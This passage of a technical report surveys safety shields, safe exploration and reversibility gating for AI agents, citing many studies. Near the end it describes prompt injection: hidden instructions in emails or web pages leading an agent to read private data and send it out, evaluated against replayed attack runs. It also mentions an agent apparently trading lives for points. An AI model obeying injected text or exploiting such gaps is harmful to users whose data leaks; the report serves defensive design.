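A shield can easily keep an agent safe by making it useless. A robot that never moves will not bump into anything in a room where nothing else moves. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

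The least restrictive shield avoids this by overriding only those actions that would immediately take the system out of the maximal safe set, which at zero tolerance is the viability kernel. The formal case for leaving the agent free otherwise comes from Hsu and colleagues, who show that an agent pursuing its task behind such a shield, with no regard for safety, can perform as well as the best policy that obeys the safety limit by itself.

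The maximal safe set is rarely known exactly, so a shield usually has to approximate it. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that tries many random sequences of future controls. It overrides the agent only if the chance of drawing a safe sequence is at most ε. The smaller ε is, the less the filter restricts the agent. At ε = 0, it intervenes only when the agent's action would leave no safe way to continue.

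### Switching at the boundary or tightening before it

A least restrictive shield often gives the agent full control until it reaches the boundary, then hands control entirely to the fallback. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) notes that this produces abrupt control, such as sudden full braking. The paper also describes a smoother version, which still intervenes only at the boundary but picks the safe action closest to the one the agent intended.

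A control barrier function tightens the limits earlier. It is a margin b that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter chooses the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −α × b

The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. The positive constant α determines how early these limits start to restrict the agent.

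For LaValle's vehicle, the safety value d − v²/2 can serve as the margin b. At speed 2 and with α = 1, the rule gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall | Margin b | Hard switch | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | No limit | May accelerate by up to 1 |
| 4 | 2 | No limit | May keep its speed but not accelerate |
| 3 | 1 | No limit | Must brake at half strength or more |
| 2 | 0 | Must brake fully | Must brake fully |

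The gradual limits make the ride smoother and leave some room for late or slightly wrong measurements. They also restrict the vehicle more than safety requires, since at distance 3 it could still have coasted for a moment. A larger α makes the limits behave more like the hard switch.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) starts with a basic filter that mixes the agent's command with braking in a fixed ratio once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. The paper then adds a score for how far the agent can be trusted on the current information, so that the filter can be stricter when trust is low.

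Tool calls usually either run or don't, so a hard switch suits most of them. Gradual limits make more sense for quantities such as money. Suppose an agent may spend at most a tenth of whatever an account holds above a fixed reserve. If the account holds $1,000 above the reserve, the first payment can be up to $100, and if the agent spends all of that, the next can be up to $90. The agent would never touch the reserve.

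### Intervening when the backup would be safer

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proposed a rule that compares the agent with its fallback, which they call the backup policy. Their method, SAILR, intervenes if

risk of taking the action and then following the backup − risk of following the backup now > η

where η is a small threshold. Suppose the agent wants to wait in C, cancellations succeed half the time, and the backup always cancels. Waiting carries a risk of 100% against 50% for the backup, so SAILR intervenes. If the deletion can no longer be cancelled, both risks are 100%. The difference is then zero, and SAILR leaves the agent alone. A fixed threshold would keep overriding the agent there, although the backup could achieve nothing.

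SAILR guarantees that the shielded agent's risk is at most

risk of the backup from the start + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

γ is the discount factor, and σ allows for risk estimates that are too optimistic. If the estimates are perfect and η is zero, the agent is at least as safe as the backup. But with γ = 0.99, an η of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points to the risk, because the agent may use the full allowance at every step. The backup only has to be safe from the agent's starting point, not from every state.

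SAILR also teaches the agent to act safely without the shield. During training, each intervention counts as the end of the episode and brings a penalty, so the agent learns to avoid situations that trigger one. If training succeeds, nearly the same safety guarantee holds after the developer removes the shield. The agent may lose some performance, depending on how often the best policy would have triggered an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum total reward of 100, if that policy has a 1% chance of triggering an intervention, the loss is at most 2 points. In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than the standard methods they tested.

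### ReGuard: recovering instead of refusing

Developers often give a language model a guardrail, a filter that classifies its outputs and refuses the unsafe ones. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that such a guardrail has a monitor but no real fallback policy. Their alternative, ReGuard, is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in simulators to estimate the safety value function from a text description of the situation. The training signal was the distance to an actual failure, such as a crash, rather than a judgement about the text. As a shield, ReGuard lets the agent's action through if the action's estimated value is positive. Otherwise it substitutes the action it rates safest.

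In the main test, a simulated car drove along a track past two obstacles at a constant 10 metres per second. Every half second, the driver could steer left, steer right or go straight, but could not brake. ReGuard first drove by itself, using only a text description of the car's position and surroundings. It finished safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that saw the true state instead of text finished in 85.2%, so ReGuard kept most of the achievable safety when working from text. GPT-5, restricted to minimal reasoning, finished in 39.5% of runs and GPT-4o in 31.7%. Neither GPT model had any training on the track, while ReGuard had 66 hours of it, and both GPT models are now dated.

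Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to shield three Llama models that were driving. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, that they had trained to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. When LlamaGuard predicted a failure, it stopped the simulation. This produced the lowest failure rate, but they call it cheating because a real car doesn't have that option. The Llama models reached the finish no more often with LlamaGuard than without a shield. All three finished most often with ReGuard, which didn't need retraining for any of them.

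LlamaGuard's warnings also came too late. Pandya and colleagues paired it with a fallback policy that had finished 81.9% of runs when driving alone, more than ReGuard did, but the success rate hardly improved. In half a second, the car travels 5 metres and can move only about 1 metre sideways, while the obstacles are about 20 metres across. By the time the next step would cause a crash, even a good fallback policy may be unable to avoid it. ReGuard's monitor and fallback learn together, so the monitor can hand control to the fallback while it can still avoid a crash.

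ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback would have kept the car safe, but it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback would have failed. The second figure, the true-negative rate, matters most for a shield because the other 44% are missed hazards. An operator could set ReGuard to require a larger margin before it approves an action, but that would cause more false stops.

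In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a human driver simulated by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. This is little evidence that ReGuard can choose the right manoeuvre, because its prompt already contained the correct steering action. A shield can leave an agent mostly free only if the agent mostly stays out of danger. In this test ReGuard intervened at 62.1% of the steps, and Pandya and colleagues point out that a weak driver needs frequent correction.

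In the shopping test, the agent started with a cart that exceeded its $50 budget and could remove at most five items before the checkout went ahead. ReGuard got seven of eight carts under the limit, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. Three small Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the better systems, but the result suggests that a general model may already be able to recover in familiar situations.

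Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many software tasks lack.

### When no safe action remains

An agent can end up in a doomed state despite its shield, for example because the model was wrong or another program changed something. Designs handle this differently. The relative probabilistic shield still permits the least risky action, while SAILR hands control to the agent if the backup can't help. With a control barrier function, there may be no action that satisfies the filter's inequality, and *Physical AI* warns that the filter needs a separate fallback for this case. Choosing the least risky action makes sense while harm is uncertain, since even a 50% chance of saving the data is worth taking, but once harm is certain, all that remains is to limit the damage.

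Many software agents can simply do nothing as a fallback. In A or B, the file-tidying agent can pause for an hour without losing any data, so a gate can safely refuse a tool call or hold it until a person answers. A robot that moves one step at a time can often pause too. Thea lets its model stop and ask the user when it is unsure.

In a moving vehicle, an agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer as the car approaches an obstacle at speed. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fallbacks that must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", where it can safely remain, such as standing on the hard shoulder. The vehicle has to get there in a limited time and stay safe on the way. The shield must therefore plan for stopping while there is still room to do it.

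Some software tasks have the same problem. In the shopping test, an agent that did nothing would exceed the budget at checkout. In state C, a gate that refused every tool call would also refuse the cancellation, and the queued deletion would destroy the data. Software designers can often remove this danger by changing what happens by default. If the queue dropped every deletion that nobody confirmed, doing nothing would be safe in C too, because it would lead back to B.

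## Can an agent learn where danger begins without causing the harm?

A shield can enforce a boundary only if its location is known. Without a model to compute the boundary from, the agent has to learn it, and the most direct evidence comes from crossing it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent has to fail a few times if it learns only from its own actions and failure is its only safety signal.

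The alternatives to learning by causing the harm take their evidence from sources such as a game, a simulator, old records or a person who can step in. Some also keep the agent in states from which it can still turn back. Each depends on an assumption that may not hold for the task.

### Failing where it is cheap

Lipton and colleagues let their agents fail in games, where losing a life does no real harm. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. Such an agent needs failures to learn about danger and new failures to keep from forgetting it. Once it avoids catastrophes, they drop out of the recent experience it trains on. Its estimates for the dangerous states then drift, and the agent returns to those states. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the examples that carry the penalty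 drop out too.

Researchers built a very simple game to show the problem. A player on a hill earns more the higher she stands, but dies if she goes over the edge at the top. A standard agent quickly learned to turn back before the edge, but with further training it collapsed into always walking towards it.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, works in three steps.

1. After each catastrophe, the training program stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer, which keeps them permanently. The number k is the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer.
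2. A second network, the fear model F, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. It learns to estimate the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within k steps.
3. The program subtracts a penalty from the value that the agent's Q estimate is trained to match:

new target = usual target − λ × F(next state)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty changes what the agent maximises, it could also steer the agent away from good behaviour. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy spends a share ε of its time in danger states, the agent loses at most λ × ε of average reward. The penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λ × ε. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as high as this penalised score, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score.

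The Atari experiments used λ = 0.5, so an ε of 1% would reduce reward by at most 0.005 per step. The hill game used λ = 40, so the same ε would allow a loss of 0.4, nearly half the maximum reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only if good policies hardly ever need to go near danger. The file-tidying agent has to go near it, because it can't move the live files without the password. With a fear radius of 2, a deletion that went wrong would put both B and C in the danger buffer, and the penalty would discourage the agent from fetching the password. The penalty applies to states rather than actions, although only one action in B is dangerous.

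A radius that is too small causes a different problem, because the warning can come too late. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave milder warnings of 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers settled on a radius of 20 for this task, while 5 was enough on the hill, where the player can escape within a few steps.

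The right radius depends on how far in advance the harm becomes inevitable, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. In Hans and colleagues' gas turbine, a radius of 5 would mark only states from which the harm can no longer be avoided.

Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three Atari games, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it found a strategy that gave up lives to score points. Unlike a shield, a penalty leaves that option open.

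### Practising before the real task

An agent can also fail in a practice environment and take only the warning signal to the real one. Entezami and colleagues first trained their grid-world agent, which has to get past a moving obstacle, for 4,000 episodes in a small practice grid, where it chose actions at random 60% of the time. The program labelled every state from which the agent went on to hit the obstacle within two steps. A classifier then learned to recognise these states with 92% accuracy, using the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and obstacle were facing.

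These features mean the same thing in any grid, so the agent could use the classifier in three larger grids it had never seen. The agent learned its task there by trial and error, and the fixed safe policy took over whenever the classifier gave a warning. The share of training episodes that ended in a collision fell from 13–29% to 3–6% with Q-learning, and from 9–17% to 1–3% with a related algorithm. The agents also reached their goal more often.

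The method assumes that danger works the same way in the practice environment as in the real one, and that someone can write a safe policy beforehand. In a grid, that policy is easy to write because the agent can just stand still. The practice environment is harder to get right. If a practice file store restored deleted files from a backup, an agent would learn that deletions are harmless.

### Learning from recorded failures

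In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) start from a set of recorded steps that includes failures. For their navigation tasks, they made these records by placing the agent at various points and steering it into the nearest obstacle, so people decided when and how these failures happened.

A network called a safety critic learns from the records to estimate the risk that an action will lead to a later failure. The agent follows a task policy, which optimizes only for reward, unless the critic's estimate is too high. It then switches to a recovery policy, which acts only to lower that estimate. Both policies and the critic keep learning during the task.

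When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy still learns as if its own proposed action had produced the result. Alshiekh and colleagues considered assigning credit this way in their work on shields. The agent learns that heading for the wall gets it turned around, which wastes time, so it has some reason to avoid the wall. Without this relabelling of actions, a robot rarely succeeded in a test where it had to pull out one block without toppling the others.

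Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by successes per failure. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. They also tested it on a surgical robot arm, which had to steer by camera to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. There it did three times better than the next best method, though with only three runs per method.

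The system needed the recorded failures. In the block task, it performed well with 1,000 recorded steps and did not need 20,000, but it did worse with fewer than 1,000 and much worse with none. When it failed, the recovery policy was usually already in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the system could instead call a person when the recovery policy would take over. But the alarm may have come too late for anyone to help, as with LlamaGuard's warnings on the simulated track.

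Records cover only some of the actions an agent might try. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deal with the rest by training the safety critic to deliberately overestimate risk. Training pushes its estimates up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the stored experience. Actions the agent has rarely taken therefore look more dangerous than they may be. Before each step, the agent draws candidate actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimate. The threshold tightens when the agent has recently failed more often.

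In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with little or no loss of reward. The method can start without any records, but the critic is then untrained, and there were quite a few early failures even with the failure limit set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, if the limit tightens on a suitable schedule, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as much experience would then lead to roughly ten times as many failures. That is good progress for a robot that can be stood up again, but the company could not recover its data after even one failure.

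Too much caution can also stop an agent from learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studied agents that explore only inside a safe set learned from demonstrations. In one task, a simulated robot had to steer around a block to reach a goal. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it never earned any reward. It kept missing the goal, so the learned safe set shrank until almost every move seemed unsafe and the robot stayed where it started.

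The remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the latest 25 episodes from the agent's memory if they went badly. The robot could then learn from as few as 25 demonstrations. The method needs some demonstrations that reach the goal, and it risks deleting episodes that went badly because of a real danger.

### States with no way back

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of failure given how the agent behaves now. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, instead look for dead-ends, which are states where a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does. Dead-ends are a narrower category than doomed states. If cancellations succeed half the time, C is doomed under a 10% limit but isn't a dead-end, because the data may still survive.

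They use a rule called the security condition:

if an action leads to a dead-end or directly to the bad outcome with probability at least λ, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ

So an agent should choose an action that is 80% likely to end in one of these ways no more than 20% of the time. Nobody has to know these probabilities beforehand. Suppose the learner receives a reward of −1 for a bad outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best value it can achieve after an action is then minus the lowest risk, the quantity that reachability analysis computes from a model. Fatemi and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies the security condition if

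probability of choosing the action ≤ 1 − lowest risk after the action

The rule excludes an action that is certain to end badly, but it is loose for actions that are only likely to. If cancellations succeed half the time, it would let the agent choose "delete" in B on half of its visits. Each visit would then carry a 25% chance of losing the data, even if the agent always tried to cancel. An operator with a 10% limit would need a stricter rule.

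Fatemi and colleagues applied the idea to the hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 1,881 of whom died. The records contained 44 measurements, summarised every four hours, and 25 possible treatments, each a combination of a fluid dose and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. One network estimated the lowest risk of death after each treatment, and another estimated the best chance of recovery. The system raised a red flag when the first estimate rose above about 25% and the second fell below about 75%.

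The test covered 2,942 patients whose records the system had not trained on, 282 of whom died. Twenty-four hours before death, the system flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it flagged 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Flags lasting more than eight hours occurred in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors. The system rarely raised false alarms, but most of the patients who died had no red flag a day before death.

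A 25% risk is also far from certainty, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a mathematical dead-end. Around the time of the first flags, the networks rated other treatments as considerably safer than those the doctors gave, but the records can't show what the other treatments would have done. Doctors may give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a drug can look dangerous because of who received it. Fatemi and colleagues also did not test the system on another hospital's data.

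The system learned without causing new harm, but only because it had records of many past deaths. A company that has never lost a database has no such records to learn from.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with Recovery RL. The paper compares an agent in training to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the learner could keep practising there. The safety critic therefore estimates an action's risk assuming that the recovery policy takes over immediately afterwards.

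They prove that the agent can then explore at least as much as under Recovery RL. The best possible recovery policy has the lowest risk of any policy, so any action within the risk limit under another policy is also within it under the best one. They also prove that the agent never enters a dead-end, but only if nothing in the environment happens by chance and harm always follows a dead-end within a known number of steps. Both results assume that training has found the best recovery policy and estimated its risk correctly.

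Their experiments used simulated robots that had to reach a target without entering unsafe areas. In the three harder tasks, the results were:

| Robot | Measure | No safety method | Recovery RL | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Violations in training | 12,375 | 408 | 236 |
| Point | Reward after training | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| Car | Violations in training | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 |
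| Car | Reward after training | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| Four-legged | Violations in training | 31,450 | 546 | 706 |
| Four-legged | Reward after training | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With the point robot and the car, Recovery RL prevented most violations but left the agent barely able to do its task, while the new method kept nearly all of the reward or even increased it. But under the new method, the four-legged robot earned no more reward than with Recovery RL, and the trained car still broke the rules in 9% of test episodes, compared with 4% for Recovery RL. The table leaves out the failures in the two million recorded steps that both methods learned from beforehand. Half of those steps came from an agent trained without protection and half from random actions.

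Zhang and colleagues also added their recovery policy and critic to a point-robot policy trained without them. Its violation rate fell from 75% of test episodes to zero, and its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6.

### Exploring only where return is possible

Other methods need no record of failures because they keep the agent where it has a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it, when called back at a random moment, can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. Similarly, a beginner flying a model helicopter stays low enough that switching off the engine is always a safe way to land.

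An agent needs to know which route leads back, not only that one exists. Suppose it has two equally likely maps of an area, and the way home runs to the left on one and to the right on the other. Entering the area is unsafe, even though both maps contain a return route, because the agent doesn't know which way to turn. Moldovan and Abbeel also object to sorting states and actions into safe and unsafe ones. In one of their examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state but differ in how often they take a risk afterwards. The guard on deletions had the same problem with repeated visits to C, so it had to start counting them.

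Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their program first plans the best way home, with a penalty for uncertain terrain. It then looks for the most informative route that keeps the chance of getting home that way high enough.

The test used a height map of a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, and a simulated rover that could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. A standard explorer soon drove into a crater and got stuck. When the rover was required to keep a 98% probability of being able to return, it learned 2.4 times as much about the terrain as the standard explorer, and at 70% it learned 11 times as much. Caution helped it explore because a stuck rover learns nothing more. A 100% guarantee of return was impossible on this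 terrain.

Unlike many agents, the rover started with a rough map and a realistic estimate of the map's errors, and it could measure a slope before driving onto it. A software agent's closest equivalent to that measurement is a dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing it. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation. It starts with a set of states known to be safe and cautiously extends it, but it applies only where each action has one fixed result.

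In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) have the agent learn for itself how to undo its actions. One policy attempts the task, and a second, the reset policy, tries to return everything to the starting position. Before the agent takes an action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over immediately. As the reset policy improves, it can undo more, so the agent is allowed to go further.

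In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of times a person would have had to restore the environment by 78%, without slowing learning. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many of these interventions as with standard training and earned more reward. A simulated arm pushing a puck needed half as many.

These numbers didn't fall to zero. The reset policy learns what it can't undo partly by trying and failing, so the agent still reaches some irreversible states early in training. The program treats a state as irreversible only after several failed attempts to reset it. Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that the agent can complete the task in at least one way that it can undo, which isn't true if the task is to send an email. A reset policy also restores only what its reward measures. If that reward checked only whether the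 agent had returned the password, a visit to B would count as undone even if the live data were gone.

### Borrowing a person's judgement

A person often knows that an action is dangerous without having seen it go wrong. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for four and a half hours and block every action that would cause a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training. The researchers set the classifier to block too much rather than too little.

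In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defences. The agents learned both games without causing a catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong classifier also worked when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the catastrophe. In a third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The death rate fell by a factor of 50, but the agent still found situations in which the classifier failed.

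Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment, which they call locally avoidable. The person could recognise what this report calls the precursor region because it lay directly beside the harm. Losing a point in Pong is different, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would have to play well to notice it.

The person must also react fast enough and have enough time to supervise. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down during the watching phase, and they estimate that some other Atari games would need years of human attention. More recent work tries to reduce this burden. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that people usually still have to monitor a learning robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot and also decides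 when to hand control back. A person can still take over as a last resort. Like other learned monitors, the second agent has to recognise danger that it may not have met.

Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts in a situation unlike any it has seen. In familiar situations it acts alone, using what it has learned from the mentor. They prove that, over time, both the agent's average loss of reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero. The result holds even where mistakes are irreversible, and the agent never has to try the dangerous action itself. The method also answers the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because the agent asks the mentor which of the two actions to take.

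The proof assumes that a competent mentor is available and that the mentor's answers carry over between similar situations. The second assumption may be harder to meet for software. A live database and its test copy can look identical except for one word in an address. If the agent's measure of similarity gives that word little weight, the agent will treat the live database as familiar and delete it without asking the mentor.

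## Which actions of a software agent cannot be undone?

A gate can check whether anyone could undo the proposed tool call, rather than whether the situation looks familiar. The tool's name is seldom enough to determine this. Deleting a file, for example, can be undone if a complete copy exists but is otherwise permanent.

### Restoring, compensating, or neither

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

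1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. The agent can write that state back with the permissions it already has, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An edit to a private file can meet all three. A mistaken payment usually can't, because the money has already reached someone else. A refund compensates for the payment, meaning that a further action leads to a state the owner accepts as good enough, at a known and limited cost. A published message may be impossible to undo or compensate for, because the people who read it still know what it said after it is deleted.

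Researchers disagree about which actions are compensable and which are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which view fits depends on the harm, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a password.

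An irreversible action also isn't necessarily harmful. An agent can't unsend a correct invoice, for example, but sending it does no harm. A payment that is returned next week, however, can leave the payer unable to cover the rent today. Waghmare and Sufi therefore consider reversibility alongside the severity of the effect and whether the agent has permission. A gate based only on reversibility would stop many harmless calls and allow some that cause serious temporary harm.

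### Five classes of tool

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. They used AI to help draft a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that supply tools to agents. The examples below include Git, which records successive versions of files, and SQL, a language for database commands.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the registry | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
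| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Run a read-only database query | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three conditions | Record a new version in Git | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Create a database table | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Close a browser tab | 7.3% |
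| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Run an SQL command that changes data | 21.5% |

A call takes the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. Rules about a call's arguments can lower its class, but only for narrowly defined forms, because a call that looks harmless may not be. For example, an SQL command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something. By default, the gate refers R2, R3 and R4 calls to a person and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the application's existing rules.

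An action's class also depends on how the operator has set things up. In the file-tidying example, deleting the live data is R4 because no backup exists. If an administrator kept a backup that only she could restore, the deletion would be R3. It could be R1 if the agent could restore a complete copy itself and no outsider had been affected in the meantime.

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4. In Anthropic's study of February 2026, only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that study counted the calls agents made, not the tools available to them. Nearly half of the calls it counted came from software engineering, where agents mostly work on files they can change again. Sampling individual calls also gives extra weight to long jobs with many small edits.

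Anthropic's model, Claude, judged each call from context such as the agent's instructions, but it couldn't distinguish real actions from those in tests. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. Up to 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, which may have kept the rate of irreversible calls low. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 calls in a job would make four irreversible ones on average.

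The registry's labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, because the only reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions as he rated.

For tools that the registry placed in R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 for the three classes in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, Sufi left one in that class and moved the other 30 higher, so the default gate would have to ask about them. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who would carry out the recovery. People may therefore agree on the clearest cases but disagree about where a gate should begin to ask.

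### What the tools' own labels leave out

Many tools come with safety labels. Most reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting a server's tools to a host, the application that runs the model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains on its blog that a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool:

- whether it only reads
- whether its changes are destructive
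- whether repeating a call is safe
- whether it deals with the outside world

If a server leaves the hints out, the host is supposed to assume the worst.

A server can give a false hint, such as labeling a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files, so under the standard, hosts should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. For firm guarantees, the Model Context Protocol project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment.

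Even hints given in good faith leave out a lot. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and compared the results with the registry. The classes differed for 118 tools, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. No combination of hints means "compensable" (R2), so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison were mismatches. If a gate required a question for every tool at R2 or above, relying on the hints would have added 41 questions that were unnecessary according to the registry and skipped 20 that were necessary. The registry is itself a draft, so some of the mismatches may be due to errors in it.

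Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, studied how 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry use the hints. They found them widespread but coarse. No hint gives a program all the information it needs to recover safely, such as how to check whether a call took effect or how to compensate for it.

Hosts also make little use of the labels. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 popular hosts and developer toolkits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the program handled an ordinary call. They also estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, with a plausible range of 43% to 88%.

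They then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. By default, the call could run without enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If applications asked the user about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But the sample also contained tools that had looked destructive and were not. For those, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Relying on the labels could therefore prevent many missed hazards, but it would also interrupt users unnecessarily much more often.

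### How reading can make a later message irreversible

A label on a single tool can't account for risks that depend on what the agent did before. For example, a short message to an unfamiliar address can't reveal much if the agent has read nothing confidential, but if it has just read the payroll, the message could disclose everyone's salary, which no later action could undo.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can exploit this combination because a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from ones an attacker has hidden in an email or on a web page. The hidden text can make the agent read private data and send it away. Each tool may be unremarkable on its own. The Model Context Protocol project concludes that the risk is a property of the whole session,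 since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

The state therefore includes what the agent has read. Reading changes nothing outside the agent, but it can move the agent from the free region into the precursor region, where one message would do irreversible harm.

Waghmare and Sufi built a session guard around this idea. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all its destinations are on an approved list. Fetching a web page can count as sending, because the requested address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

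They replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two test suites for agents and counted where the guard would have asked a person. In 949 runs, someone had planted malicious instructions. The test suite scored the attack as successful in 47 of these, and in 29 the researchers could identify the action responsible. They compared the guard with two simpler rules:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
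|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard covered 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests in harmless runs. All 11 depended on treating web retrieval as a way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web retrieval as ordinary reading, the guard stopped only 18 attack actions.

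The evidence is narrow. All 11 extra cases came from one simulated workplace, and all the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. A replay also can't show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

The guard also asked often. Its 1,904 requests covered about 22% of the calls in harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a question. Most of the requests came from customer-service tasks, where the agent's job is to change bookings or orders.

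### Searching for a way back before acting

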